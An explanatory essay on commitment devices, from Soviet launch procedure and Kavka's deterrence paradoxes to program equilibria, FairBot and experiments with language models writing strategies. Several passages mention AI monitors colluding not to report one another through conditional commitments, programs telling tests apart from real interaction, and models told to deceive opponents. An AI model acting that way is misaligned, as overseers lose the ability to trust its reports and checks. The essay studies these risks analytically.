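This fits Podvig's broader findings on Soviet planning. In the late 1960s a government commission considered launching on warning, before any enemy missile had landed, but recommended absorbing the attack and then retaliating. Planners expected to lose a significant part of their land-based force. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

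Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, has said that Russia has modernised Perimeter, according to a news report translated by Russian Defense Policy. Since 2020, Russia has also reserved the right in its published doctrine to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks Russia may have announced this option to create uncertainty, and he sees no sign that the basic procedure has changed.

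### False alarms and the people who stopped them

In 1960, Schelling wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about hints from Soviet leaders and others that seagulls or meteors could look like aircraft or missiles on radar. The best-known false alarm came from satellites on the night of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported several missiles launched from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, checked for visual confirmation, concluded that the alarm was false and reported this to his superiors.

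Podvig's account of the Soviet launch procedure suggests that Petrov, who is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war, was the first of several safeguards. If he had reported the alarm as real, the leaders would still have had to agree on a preliminary command. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and there would have been none. The same safeguards applied in January 1995, when Russian radar detected a Black Brant research rocket from Norway. But they work only if people follow the procedure, and people might not have done so in the autumn of 1983, when relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were extremely tense.

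The 1983 alarm also shows why the choice of trigger matters. A machine that launched on satellite warnings alone would have started a war that night, while one that waited for nuclear explosions would not have. But waiting works only if the weapons and the links to them survive the first explosions, which is why the Soviet Union spent heavily on hardening its missiles in the 1980s.

Leskelä argues that even a simple automatic device needs a designer who understands the environment well enough to choose the right trigger, and that it can't adapt to unforeseen events. RAND lists a false indication by Perimeter as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war. Under the conditions Podvig describes, several things would have to go wrong together, but they might have a common cause. If the leaders had already sent the preliminary command in a crisis, a single accidental nuclear explosion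 in Moscow could supply the evidence of an attack and silence the people who could explain it.

Requiring an officer to approve each launch changes both sides of the test. Suppose an automatic device has a 0.005 chance of a false launch and fails the test by 0.1. An officer might cut that chance to 0.0005. But enemies may suspect that he would refuse to launch, so suppose the chance of attack rises from 0.005 to 0.008. The benefit of the device falls from 1.5 to 1.2, but its harm falls from 1.6 to 0.31. With these numbers, which are also invented, the less certain threat is much better.

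In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons, in a paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use such weapons. These are political statements with no means of inspection. They rule out a fully automatic launch, but they could allow an arrangement like Perimeter's reserve post, where a few officers decide.

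### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

If an officer or a president makes the final decision, the threat depends on what that person intends to do. Kavka asked whether a good person could have the necessary intention. He described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, but if it failed, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might endanger the human race.

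Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He argued that an intention usually matters only because it leads to the act, but an intention to retaliate has effects of its own on the enemy, and if it deters an attack, there is no occasion to retaliate. Most people assume that it is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do, and with good reason, since someone who plans a murder is hardly better because the victim dies of a heart attack first. The philosopher Anthony Kenny and others hold this view and conclude that nuclear deterrence is immoral.

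Kavka next concluded that a rational and good person could not form this intention, even though forming it would be right. She could make herself pledge to retaliate. But to rationally intend to retaliate, she has to be moved by her reasons for retaliating, and she knows that the reasons against it are conclusive. A vengeful person could form the intention without this difficulty.

She might therefore have a duty to corrupt herself, for instance by going through a re-education programme in the hope of coming to value revenge above innocent lives. Kavka saw this altered future self as a third kind of substitute, alongside the vengeful agent and the machine. He also concluded that a nation already vengeful enough to deter its enemies might do wrong by reforming itself.

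Kavka acknowledged that bluffing would usually be easier than acquiring a real intention to retaliate, and that few real situations meet all his conditions. But he pointed out that a leader can try to acquire the intention while bluffing in case she fails. With enough lives at stake, even a small chance of success could justify the attempt.

### The toxin puzzle and Gauthier's answer

In 1983 Kavka separated the problem of rationality from that of morality with a puzzle that involves no threat. Gauthier retells it in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). A wealthy donor will pay a woman $1 million at midnight if he believes she intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her miserable for a day but do no lasting harm. The donor is very good at detecting intentions, but he doesn't care whether she drinks it. By morning she will already have the money or not, so drinking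 can only make her ill. If she knows this at midnight, it is hard to see how she can intend to drink.

David Gauthier thought she should drink the toxin. If the donor would accept a physical device in place of her intention, she could be strapped to a couch all night with a tube in her mouth, and a timer would release the toxin at eight. Everyone would agree that an uncomfortable night and a day's illness are worth $1 million. Making up her mind to drink would get her the same money without the uncomfortable night. Gauthier concluded that her reason for drinking comes from her reason for forming the intention. If rational people can't make up their minds this way, he argued, they have to find a way around their own rationality to get what they want.

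In 1984 Gauthier had applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence. He argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is rational to retaliate when the policy fails, and that it is inconsistent to accept a policy but reject the actions it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, and one can be rational while the other is not.

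Lewis conceded one point to the other side. To form a real intention to retaliate, a leader would have to implant in herself a desire to retaliate, and retaliating would then satisfy that desire. He thought this made retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because it would still go against her other desires.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argued against the idea that it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire. In his example, two people live on a desert island, and each can tell what the other is disposed to do. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On the view Parfit rejected, it would be rational to refuse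 and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later changed his view.

By 1994 Gauthier had also withdrawn his defence of nuclear retaliation. A person passes his new test if, at the moment of acting, she expects to do better by keeping her commitment than if she had never made it. The woman who drinks the toxin passes, because she is ill but $1 million richer. So does a farmer who gets help with his harvest by promising to help his neighbour later, and then keeps the promise. Both have already received the benefit they made the commitment to get.

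A threat to retaliate has to be carried out only if it has failed to prevent an attack. A country that is attacked despite its threat gained nothing by making it, and retaliating would only leave the country worse off. Gauthier's earlier view allowed for this, since a threat can be a good gamble even if it sometimes fails. He changed his mind because the failure gives the person who made the threat new information. She now knows that the threat was a mistake, and she would be ignoring this if she carried it out.

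Gauthier still allowed some threats, if they belong to a general policy. Suppose a firm faces ten rivals, each of which would cost it $5 million by cutting prices, and fighting back costs it another $8 million each time. If the policy of fighting back deters nine rivals, the firm loses $13 million instead of $50 million, so it has reason to fight the tenth. This reasoning cannot justify what Gauthier called an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would bring disaster on its maker. Carrying it out would lose more than everything the policy had gained, so a rational person could not sincerely make it. He admitted that being unable to make such threats could sometimes expose that person to serious misfortune.

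### Whether a disposition can do the work of a device

The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's original calculation made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed the retaliation. A device can provide this guarantee. The straps on the couch hold even if the woman no longer sees a reason to drink, whereas if she had only decided at midnight to drink, she could change her mind by eight. A person may be able to rely on her own disposition for everyday promises and repeated threats. For an apocalyptic threat, Gauthier's later view implies that a rational person has to use a device or go without the threat.

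A disposition also has to be visible. Kavka assumed a perfect detector of intentions, but Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of current lie detection at roughly 70% to 80% for both truths and lies. With such a detector, a woman who sincerely intended to drink the toxin would get the $1 million 70% to 80% of the time, while one who lied would get it 20% to 30% of the time. The worse the detector, the less she gains by being sincere. In the British letters example, a 1% chance of retaliation was enough to deter, so a bluff that the enemy half believed would work almost as well as a real intention.

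A machine that retaliates automatically avoids Kavka's paradoxes, because nobody needs to intend anything after switching it on. Lewis listed automatic retaliation among the ways to deter without intending to retaliate. The machine's owner is still responsible for installing something that may kill millions of people, by mistake or for no purpose. She also gives up the chance to act on anything she learns after an attack.

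Lewis thought this chance mattered a great deal. He considered the paradox "completely bogus" as a description of American policy, because no president could know that retaliation would be useless. After an attack, she would not know how much of her country was left, how many enemy weapons remained or whether a limited response might stop the war. Either a counterattack or surrender might be right. Lewis argued that officers should intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it seemed right at the time, and that this was frightening enough to deter an attack. Even a strike aimed only at the enemy's remaining weapons would do terrible damage, and a much smaller American arsenal had seemed enough to deter Stalin.

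If Lewis is right, the chance of an attack is already low without a device, so a device could lower it only a little. But the long absence of nuclear attacks doesn't show which intentions deterred them, or whether deterrence was needed. Lewis also assumes that someone with the authority to decide would survive the first strike. The Soviet reserve command post was a way to make that more likely without handing the decision to a machine.

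## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

A retaliation device reacts to what an enemy has done. When both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma choose simultaneously, neither has done anything yet, so each has to react to the other's commitment instead. The natural pledge is "I will cooperate if and only if you are committed to do the same."

A commitment that depends on the other side's commitment seems circular. If both players promise to match each other, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible.

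The smart contracts in the coin game avoid this circle because the players commit in turn, but then who gets the coin depends on the order. Other designs let the players commit at the same time.

### Programs that read each other

The examples below use these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
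| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz has each player submit a program instead of an action. A computer lets each program read the other's text, runs both, and plays the actions they choose. He proposed that both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. This avoids circular prediction because the program only compares two texts and doesn't have to predict what the other will do. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists three descriptions of the same program that predate Tennenholtz's, the first by McAfee in 1984.

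If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If player 2 submits anything else, the texts differ and player 1's program defects, so player 2 gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3. Player 1 would also do worse by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, an equilibrium of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, because a player who changed only his own program would still get at most 1.

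Tennenholtz extended the idea to any finite game with any number of players. His general program contains an agreed action for each player and a punishment for each player who departs from the agreement. It compares every other program with its own text, and if one differs, it punishes the player who submitted it. If that player replies as well as possible, the others can hold him down to his minimax payoff, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but no lower.

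Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could produce by choosing their actions independently, at random if they like, as long as nobody gets less than their minimax payoff. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar one for repeated games that they knew long before anyone published it. Players in a repeated game punish a defection in later rounds, but here there is only one round, so the programs punish a player in that round for submitting the wrong text.

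### Commitment devices in general

Kalai and colleagues generalised this from programs to any conditional commitment device, which they define as anything that picks a player's action in response to the other player's device. It must respond to the other device and not to the action that device produces. The shops' advertisements broke this rule because each price depended on the other shop's final price. Suppose instead that each shop posts a price and promises to undercut its competitor's posted price. If both post $500, both sell at $450. The newspaper could check the advertisements and reject any that left the price undefined.

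Another of their examples is a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive and can also hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and is otherwise aggressive. With the payoffs above, the wife gets the following:

| Her choice | He hires a flexible lawyer | He hires a tough lawyer | No lawyer, he cooperates | No lawyer, he is aggressive |
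|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **No lawyer, cooperates** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **No lawyer, aggressive** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for the wife than her other choices, and it is better if the husband hires one too. The same is true for him, so they can both hire flexible lawyers and get a payoff of 3 each. The lawyers know each other's type and don't have to guess what the other will do. Hiring a lawyer is also voluntary, so either spouse can act alone, but the other side's lawyer then can't tell in advance how that spouse will behave.

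Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any two-player game with finitely many actions, a single set of voluntary devices can achieve every pair of payoffs that the players could produce together, provided each gets at least their minimax payoff. This covers more than Tennenholtz's theorem because it includes payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. In one of their games, each player gets 2 if both fight. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. If the players randomise independently, the best equal outcome is 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight or both give way. If they could toss a coin to decide who fights, each would average 5.

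The devices can include this coin toss. For example, each device could contain a choice of heads or tails, with player 1 fighting if the choices match and player 2 fighting if they don't. If one player picks at random with even odds, the other can't change the chance of a match. If a player submits a device that doesn't take part in the toss, the other player's device fights, and the player who opted out gets at most 2.

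The players' gain may come at someone else's expense. Kalai and colleagues note that promises to match any competitor's price can make it best for every seller to charge the monopoly price. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about AI systems whose job is to check one another, which might agree not to report each other if they could make conditional commitments.

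### Replacing the copy check with a proof

Tennenholtz's program defects even when the other program differs only in ways that don't affect what it does. If one player adds a space or writes the same instructions in another programming language, both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand. A program that responded to the other program's behavior would be better, but this brings back the circular problem of each program's choice depending on the other's.

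FairBot, a program from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, whether each cooperates depends on whether the other does, but by Löb's theorem both find a proof and cooperate.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains why they succeed. The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, that can express statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself. The argument has three steps:

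1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If S has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this from the text of the two programs.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

As long as the proof system proves only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. No program can get more than 3 against FairBot, so two FairBots are a program equilibrium. FairBot also cooperates with programs written quite differently from itself, if it can prove that they will cooperate. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 5 by defecting.

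This FairBot might search for a proof forever. Andrew Critch designed a version that only considers proofs up to a fixed length, and two copies of it cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists how high the limit has to be as an open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to verify that two such programs cooperate. They also worked out what happens when this limited version of FairBot meets a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. The limited FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and it gets 5 while the trusting program gets 0. The trusting program does cooperate, but FairBot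 can't find a short enough proof that it will.

Proving things about a stranger's program is hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. If the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do.

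### Replacing the proof with a simulation

A program can also find out how another behaves by running it. But if two programs each began by running the other, they would keep starting new simulations and never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates how the other player's program would act against it and copies that action.

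When two copies meet, player 1's program usually runs player 2's program, which usually runs player 1's, and so on. But each program in the chain has a 5% chance of cooperating at once, which ends the chain. The chance that the chain reaches *n* simulations is 0.95ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The average chain has 19 simulations, and only about 6 in 1,000 reach 100. When the last program cooperates, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the first program, so both players cooperate however long the chain is.

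A program that always defects would score 5 in the 5% of cases where Oesterheld's program cooperates at once, and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2. A program that cooperates some of the time does better but still averages less than 3, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are a program equilibrium. Oesterheld compares his program with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In his program, the simulation takes the place of the last round.

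With three players, each program has to simulate two others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, where ε is the chance of cooperating without simulating anyone. If ε is 5%, the average is 1.9, so there would be about 600 simulations ten levels down, and the number would keep growing. Simulating one randomly chosen player can fail for a different reason. If player 1 sees player 2 defect, she can't tell whether player 2 started it or was punishing player 3, so she doesn't know whom to punish.

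Cooper and colleagues fix both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates every player in each of those rounds by removing numbers from the start of the sequence. The simulated programs have lower counts, and a program with a count of zero acts without simulating anyone. With this shared randomness, the players can reach all feasible payoffs in which each gets more than their minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues proved that players who rely on simulation without shared randomness can't reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

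All these designs assume that each player can see the program the other will run, which may not be true of real AI systems. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. Suppose each player can switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. If neither player randomises over programs, the only outcomes left are the ordinary Nash equilibria in which each player picks a single action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect. Testing a program on sample cases doesn't solve the problem if the program can tell the tests from the real interaction.

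### When the players have private information

So far, each player has known what the other wants and can do. In *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), the economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes studied contracts that are written in a formal language and can refer to one another's text. They proved a folk theorem for players with no private information. With private information, the players can generally reach fewer outcomes than a central authority could arrange for them.

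*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) describes the outcomes players can reach if they make conditional commitments after learning their private information. Given what they know, each player must expect at least the payoff the others could hold them to. The outcome must also be incentive compatible, meaning nobody gains by acting as if their private information were different.

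The second condition can make war unavoidable. In the earlier example of a disputed territory worth 1, war destroyed a fifth of the value. Suppose country B would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only B knows which it is, and A thinks B has a one in five chance of being strong. A strong B can expect 0.56 from war and will refuse anything less. But if A gives 0.56 to any B that says it is strong, a weak B will say so too. A would then keep 0.44, which is less than the 0.496 it can expect on average from war. So no agreement that relies on B's own report of its strength can guarantee peace.

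If a strong B could prove its strength, A would give it 0.56 and keep 0.44, because A can expect only 0.24 from fighting it. However, the proof might show A where B's forces are and help A defeat them. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, propose devices that reveal private information only if the other side has made a suitable commitment. B's program could reveal B's strength only if A's program was bound to give a strong B at least 0.56. They proved a folk theorem with conditions under which the players can reach an outcome that they couldn't all improve on even with full information. The approach requires B's program to be able to prove B's strength, since a weak B could also claim to be strong.

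### Many possible outcomes

A folk theorem shows which outcomes conditional commitments make possible, but not which one the players will reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both program equilibria, and so are many unequal outcomes. Suppose the agreed programs have player 1 always cooperate and player 2 defect 60% of the time. Player 1 averages 1.2 and player 2 averages 4.2. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program always defects and player 1 gets at most 1, so she has no reason to change her program.

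In this example, player 2 would willingly carry out the punishment, since he does better by defecting anyway. The theorem also allows threats that would hurt the player making them. In the coin game, player 1 could submit a program that starts a nuclear war unless player 2's program hands over the coin. Player 2 then does best by handing it over, so this is also a program equilibrium. The outcome in which player 2 keeps the coin and player 1 accepts it is another. Each player prefers a different equilibrium, and if they submit programs meant for different ones, both may fail to get what they want.

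Some researchers have tried to narrow the range. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, proved that a suitable procedure for making commitments can always achieve Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. Efficiency rules out mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but payoffs of 3 each and the split of 1.2 and 4.2 are both efficient. Choosing between them is a problem of equilibrium selection, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call "unsolved and arguably unsolvable".

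Uneven outcomes also appear when AI systems learn to make agreements. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) cite experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. They expect that agents in real use would compete to propose the contract.

### Experiments with language models

Language models can read and write code, so researchers have begun to test these ideas with them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models could predict a program's behaviour. They asked the models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. They removed comments and disguised names in the code to check that the models weren't relying on these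 clues. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the twelve models. GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small were instructed to reason step by step, while the other two are built to do so.

| Model | Original code | Comments removed, class names disguised | All names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
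| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The models did almost as well with disguised names, so they seem to have followed the logic of the code. But even o4-mini misjudged about one program in eight, so a player who relied on it would sometimes punish cooperators or trust defectors. The opponent in this test was also very simple, whereas two conditional programs would have to reason about each other.

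Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After the programs had played ten rounds, the models could read the opponent's code and write a new program. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive where it helped. The models also played the Coin Game, a grid game in which a player can take coins that belong to the other player.

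The deceptive programs didn't do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and often ended up close to tit for tat. They analysed their opponent's code most in the first round of writing and later relied more on the opponent's past moves. Tit for tat doesn't need to read code, so the experiment can't show how much of the cooperation came from reading it.

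The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the models that only maximised their score took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive models were both stable, so the game alone did not determine the outcome, as with the folk theorems.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini wrote a program in reply to another program's code, then used the errors and scores from running it to improve it. The two sides took turns doing this. In three simple coordination games, they quickly found the best joint outcome, with total payoffs of 6 and 22 in two of them. In a harder game, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, the results were unstable and got worse in the later stages. The players in all these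 games wanted the same outcome, so neither had a reason to break an agreement. The experiment therefore tested whether models can coordinate through code, but not whether their commitments hold under temptation.

Glass used written descriptions of strategies instead of code. In each encounter, one player decided whether to keep 60 units or split them equally with the other, after reading the other's strategy. For all 81 pairings of nine strategies, Claude Opus 4.6 read both descriptions and made the decision that the deciding player's strategy called for. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it in 79 pairings and Claude Fable 5 in 78.

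The highest-scoring strategy was to share if and only if the other player would share in return. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always keeping everything. When two players both use this strategy, it allows them either to both share or to both keep everything, as with the two players who promise to match each other. Claude chose to share, which Glass attributes to the model and not to the strategy, so a different model could read the same words and choose to keep everything.

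## How others can tell that a commitment is real

In Glass's experiment, each player read the other's strategy and could be sure the other was using it. Elsewhere, a rival usually has to infer the commitment from a speech, a troop movement or a sealed machine. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that "even a slight amount of noise" in the follower's observation of the leader's move eliminates the first-mover advantage.

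### What a small chance of error does

In Bagwell's example, the leader and the follower each choose S or C. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs below, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets more from C whatever the follower does, so when both move at the same time, both choose C and get 4. If the follower can see her move before choosing his, she commits to S, his best reply is S, and she gets 5.

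Now suppose he receives a report of her move that is right 99% of the time. If he is certain that she plays S, he will treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. She could then switch to C and get 6, so this can't be an equilibrium. If he is certain that she plays C, he plays C whatever the report says, and she does best by playing C too. Both playing C is therefore the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those in which neither player randomises). The same is true even if the report is wrong only once in a million times.

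Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In the example, the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. A report of C is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is indifferent and can randomise too. If he answers a report of C by playing S 49% of the time, she has no reason to change her odds, and she averages 4.99 instead of 5. Turocy calculated that such an equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time.

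In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1% of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens used a theory of equilibrium selection to pick the equilibrium near the leader's preferred outcome. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, studied the question in an experiment with students in Berlin, who played a game with the same structure for five rounds against changing opponents. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group chose the equivalent of S.

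| Chance of a false report | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

Noise discouraged leaders at first, but they learned that followers mostly acted as if the report were true. Followers answered a report of S with C in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they would always have played C. So a noisy commitment can still work in practice. However, the experimenters had told everyone exactly how often reports were false, and a government seldom knows how often its own intelligence is wrong.

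### Tying hands and sinking costs

States have long had to convince each other that their commitments are real without any machine to inspect. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to do this. A leader ties her hands if she arranges things so that backing down later would hurt her, such as by making a public threat that voters would punish her for abandoning. She sinks costs if she spends money now that she can't recover whatever she does next, such as by mobilising troops.

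Tying hands is a commitment device because it changes what the leader will want to do later. A sunk cost doesn't change that, but it can show others what she wants. Suppose winning a disputed province is worth 10 to a state that would fight for it and 2 to a state that is bluffing. If mobilising costs 3, only the first state would mobilise, so its rival can infer from the mobilisation that the threat is serious.

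In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, though this carries a greater risk of war. Real signals are seldom purely one kind or the other. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, noted that mobilisation costs money and also improves a state's chance of winning, which makes it more willing to fight. His model includes both effects, and bluffing is possible in it.

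Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. A state pays reducible costs now but can partly recover them by keeping its word. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters pays for them at once but loses fewer people if it carries out its threat to fight. In Quek's experiments, all four signals made a claim more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

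### A promise not to use overwhelming power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply these ideas to the United States and ask how it could credibly promise restraint. Rivals might attack first, like the declining state in Powell's model, if they fear that powerful AI will give the United States lasting dominance and that it will use this dominance to end their existence as independent states. Patell and Guest think such dominance may not be possible, but the fear of it could be enough to start a war.

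Sunk costs can't show that a government is restrained here, because an aggressive government has more to gain from being believed. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing extra to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to reassure its rivals and avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war also lets it become dominant, so it would copy any payment a restrained government was willing to make. In the dispute over the province, by contrast, the state with honest intentions had more to gain from being believed.

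Tying hands can work in the model, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100. A penalty that seems huge today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a sincere government loses an election or changes its mind once dominance is within reach. The table gives their main options, several of which depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

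| Option | How it would reassure rivals | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges | Breaking them would damage the country's reputation | Voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary, and a dominant state needs its reputation less |
| AI systems trained to respect other states' sovereignty | They would refuse to help with an attack | Training is unreliable, and anyone who holds the model can cheaply undo it |
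| A stronger role for Congress | A president would have to consult it before a first strike | A short strike without soldiers might fall outside the legal definition of armed conflict |
| Assets in escrow, such as AI chips kept abroad | The country would lose them if it broke its promise | Nobody knows how much is enough, and a dominant state might take them back by force |
| "Active shields", weapons that fire only in response to an attack | They could not start a war | The country may have other weapons, and either side may try to fool the sensors |
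| Automatic degradation, such as cutting power to military data centres | A first strike would disable the attacker's own assets | A false alarm would do the same, and the country could build replacements without the mechanism |

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic degradation. If a party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Without a similar way to stop the degradation, a false alarm could be disastrous, but a dominant state might find a way to misuse that power.

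Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that removes the option to attack. Active shields are one example, and AI systems that reliably refused to help would be another. But even a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Requiring each generation to pass its limits on to the next could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

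Rivals don't need complete reassurance. In the model, a rival prefers peace as long as the chance of being destroyed, multiplied by the harm of destruction, is less than the harm of war. If destruction would be ten times as bad as war, the chance has to be below 10%. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that dominance is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined chance is 15%, so the rival attacks. Measures that cut the last chance to 30% would lower the combined chance to 9%, which is low enough for peace. These numbers are invented, but they show why several weak measures together might prevent a war even if no single measure could.

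### Mechanisms for AI systems

Voters and legislatures would do little to help AI systems convince one another that their commitments are real. Leskelä examines what might take their place if no single system or government could enforce agreements on all the others.

Early writers on AI safety often assumed that AI systems would be able to read each other's source code. Leskelä notes that systems with simple, explicit goals could go further and merge their goals into one. Being able to read each other's code would support almost any commitment, but this suits designed programs better than today's AI, which developers train without fully understanding the result. Two systems with different histories might understand each other even less well than two people do, since people share an evolutionary past. Advanced systems might eventually redesign themselves to be readable in order to gain from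 trade, but they would then be able to commit only after a dangerous early period.

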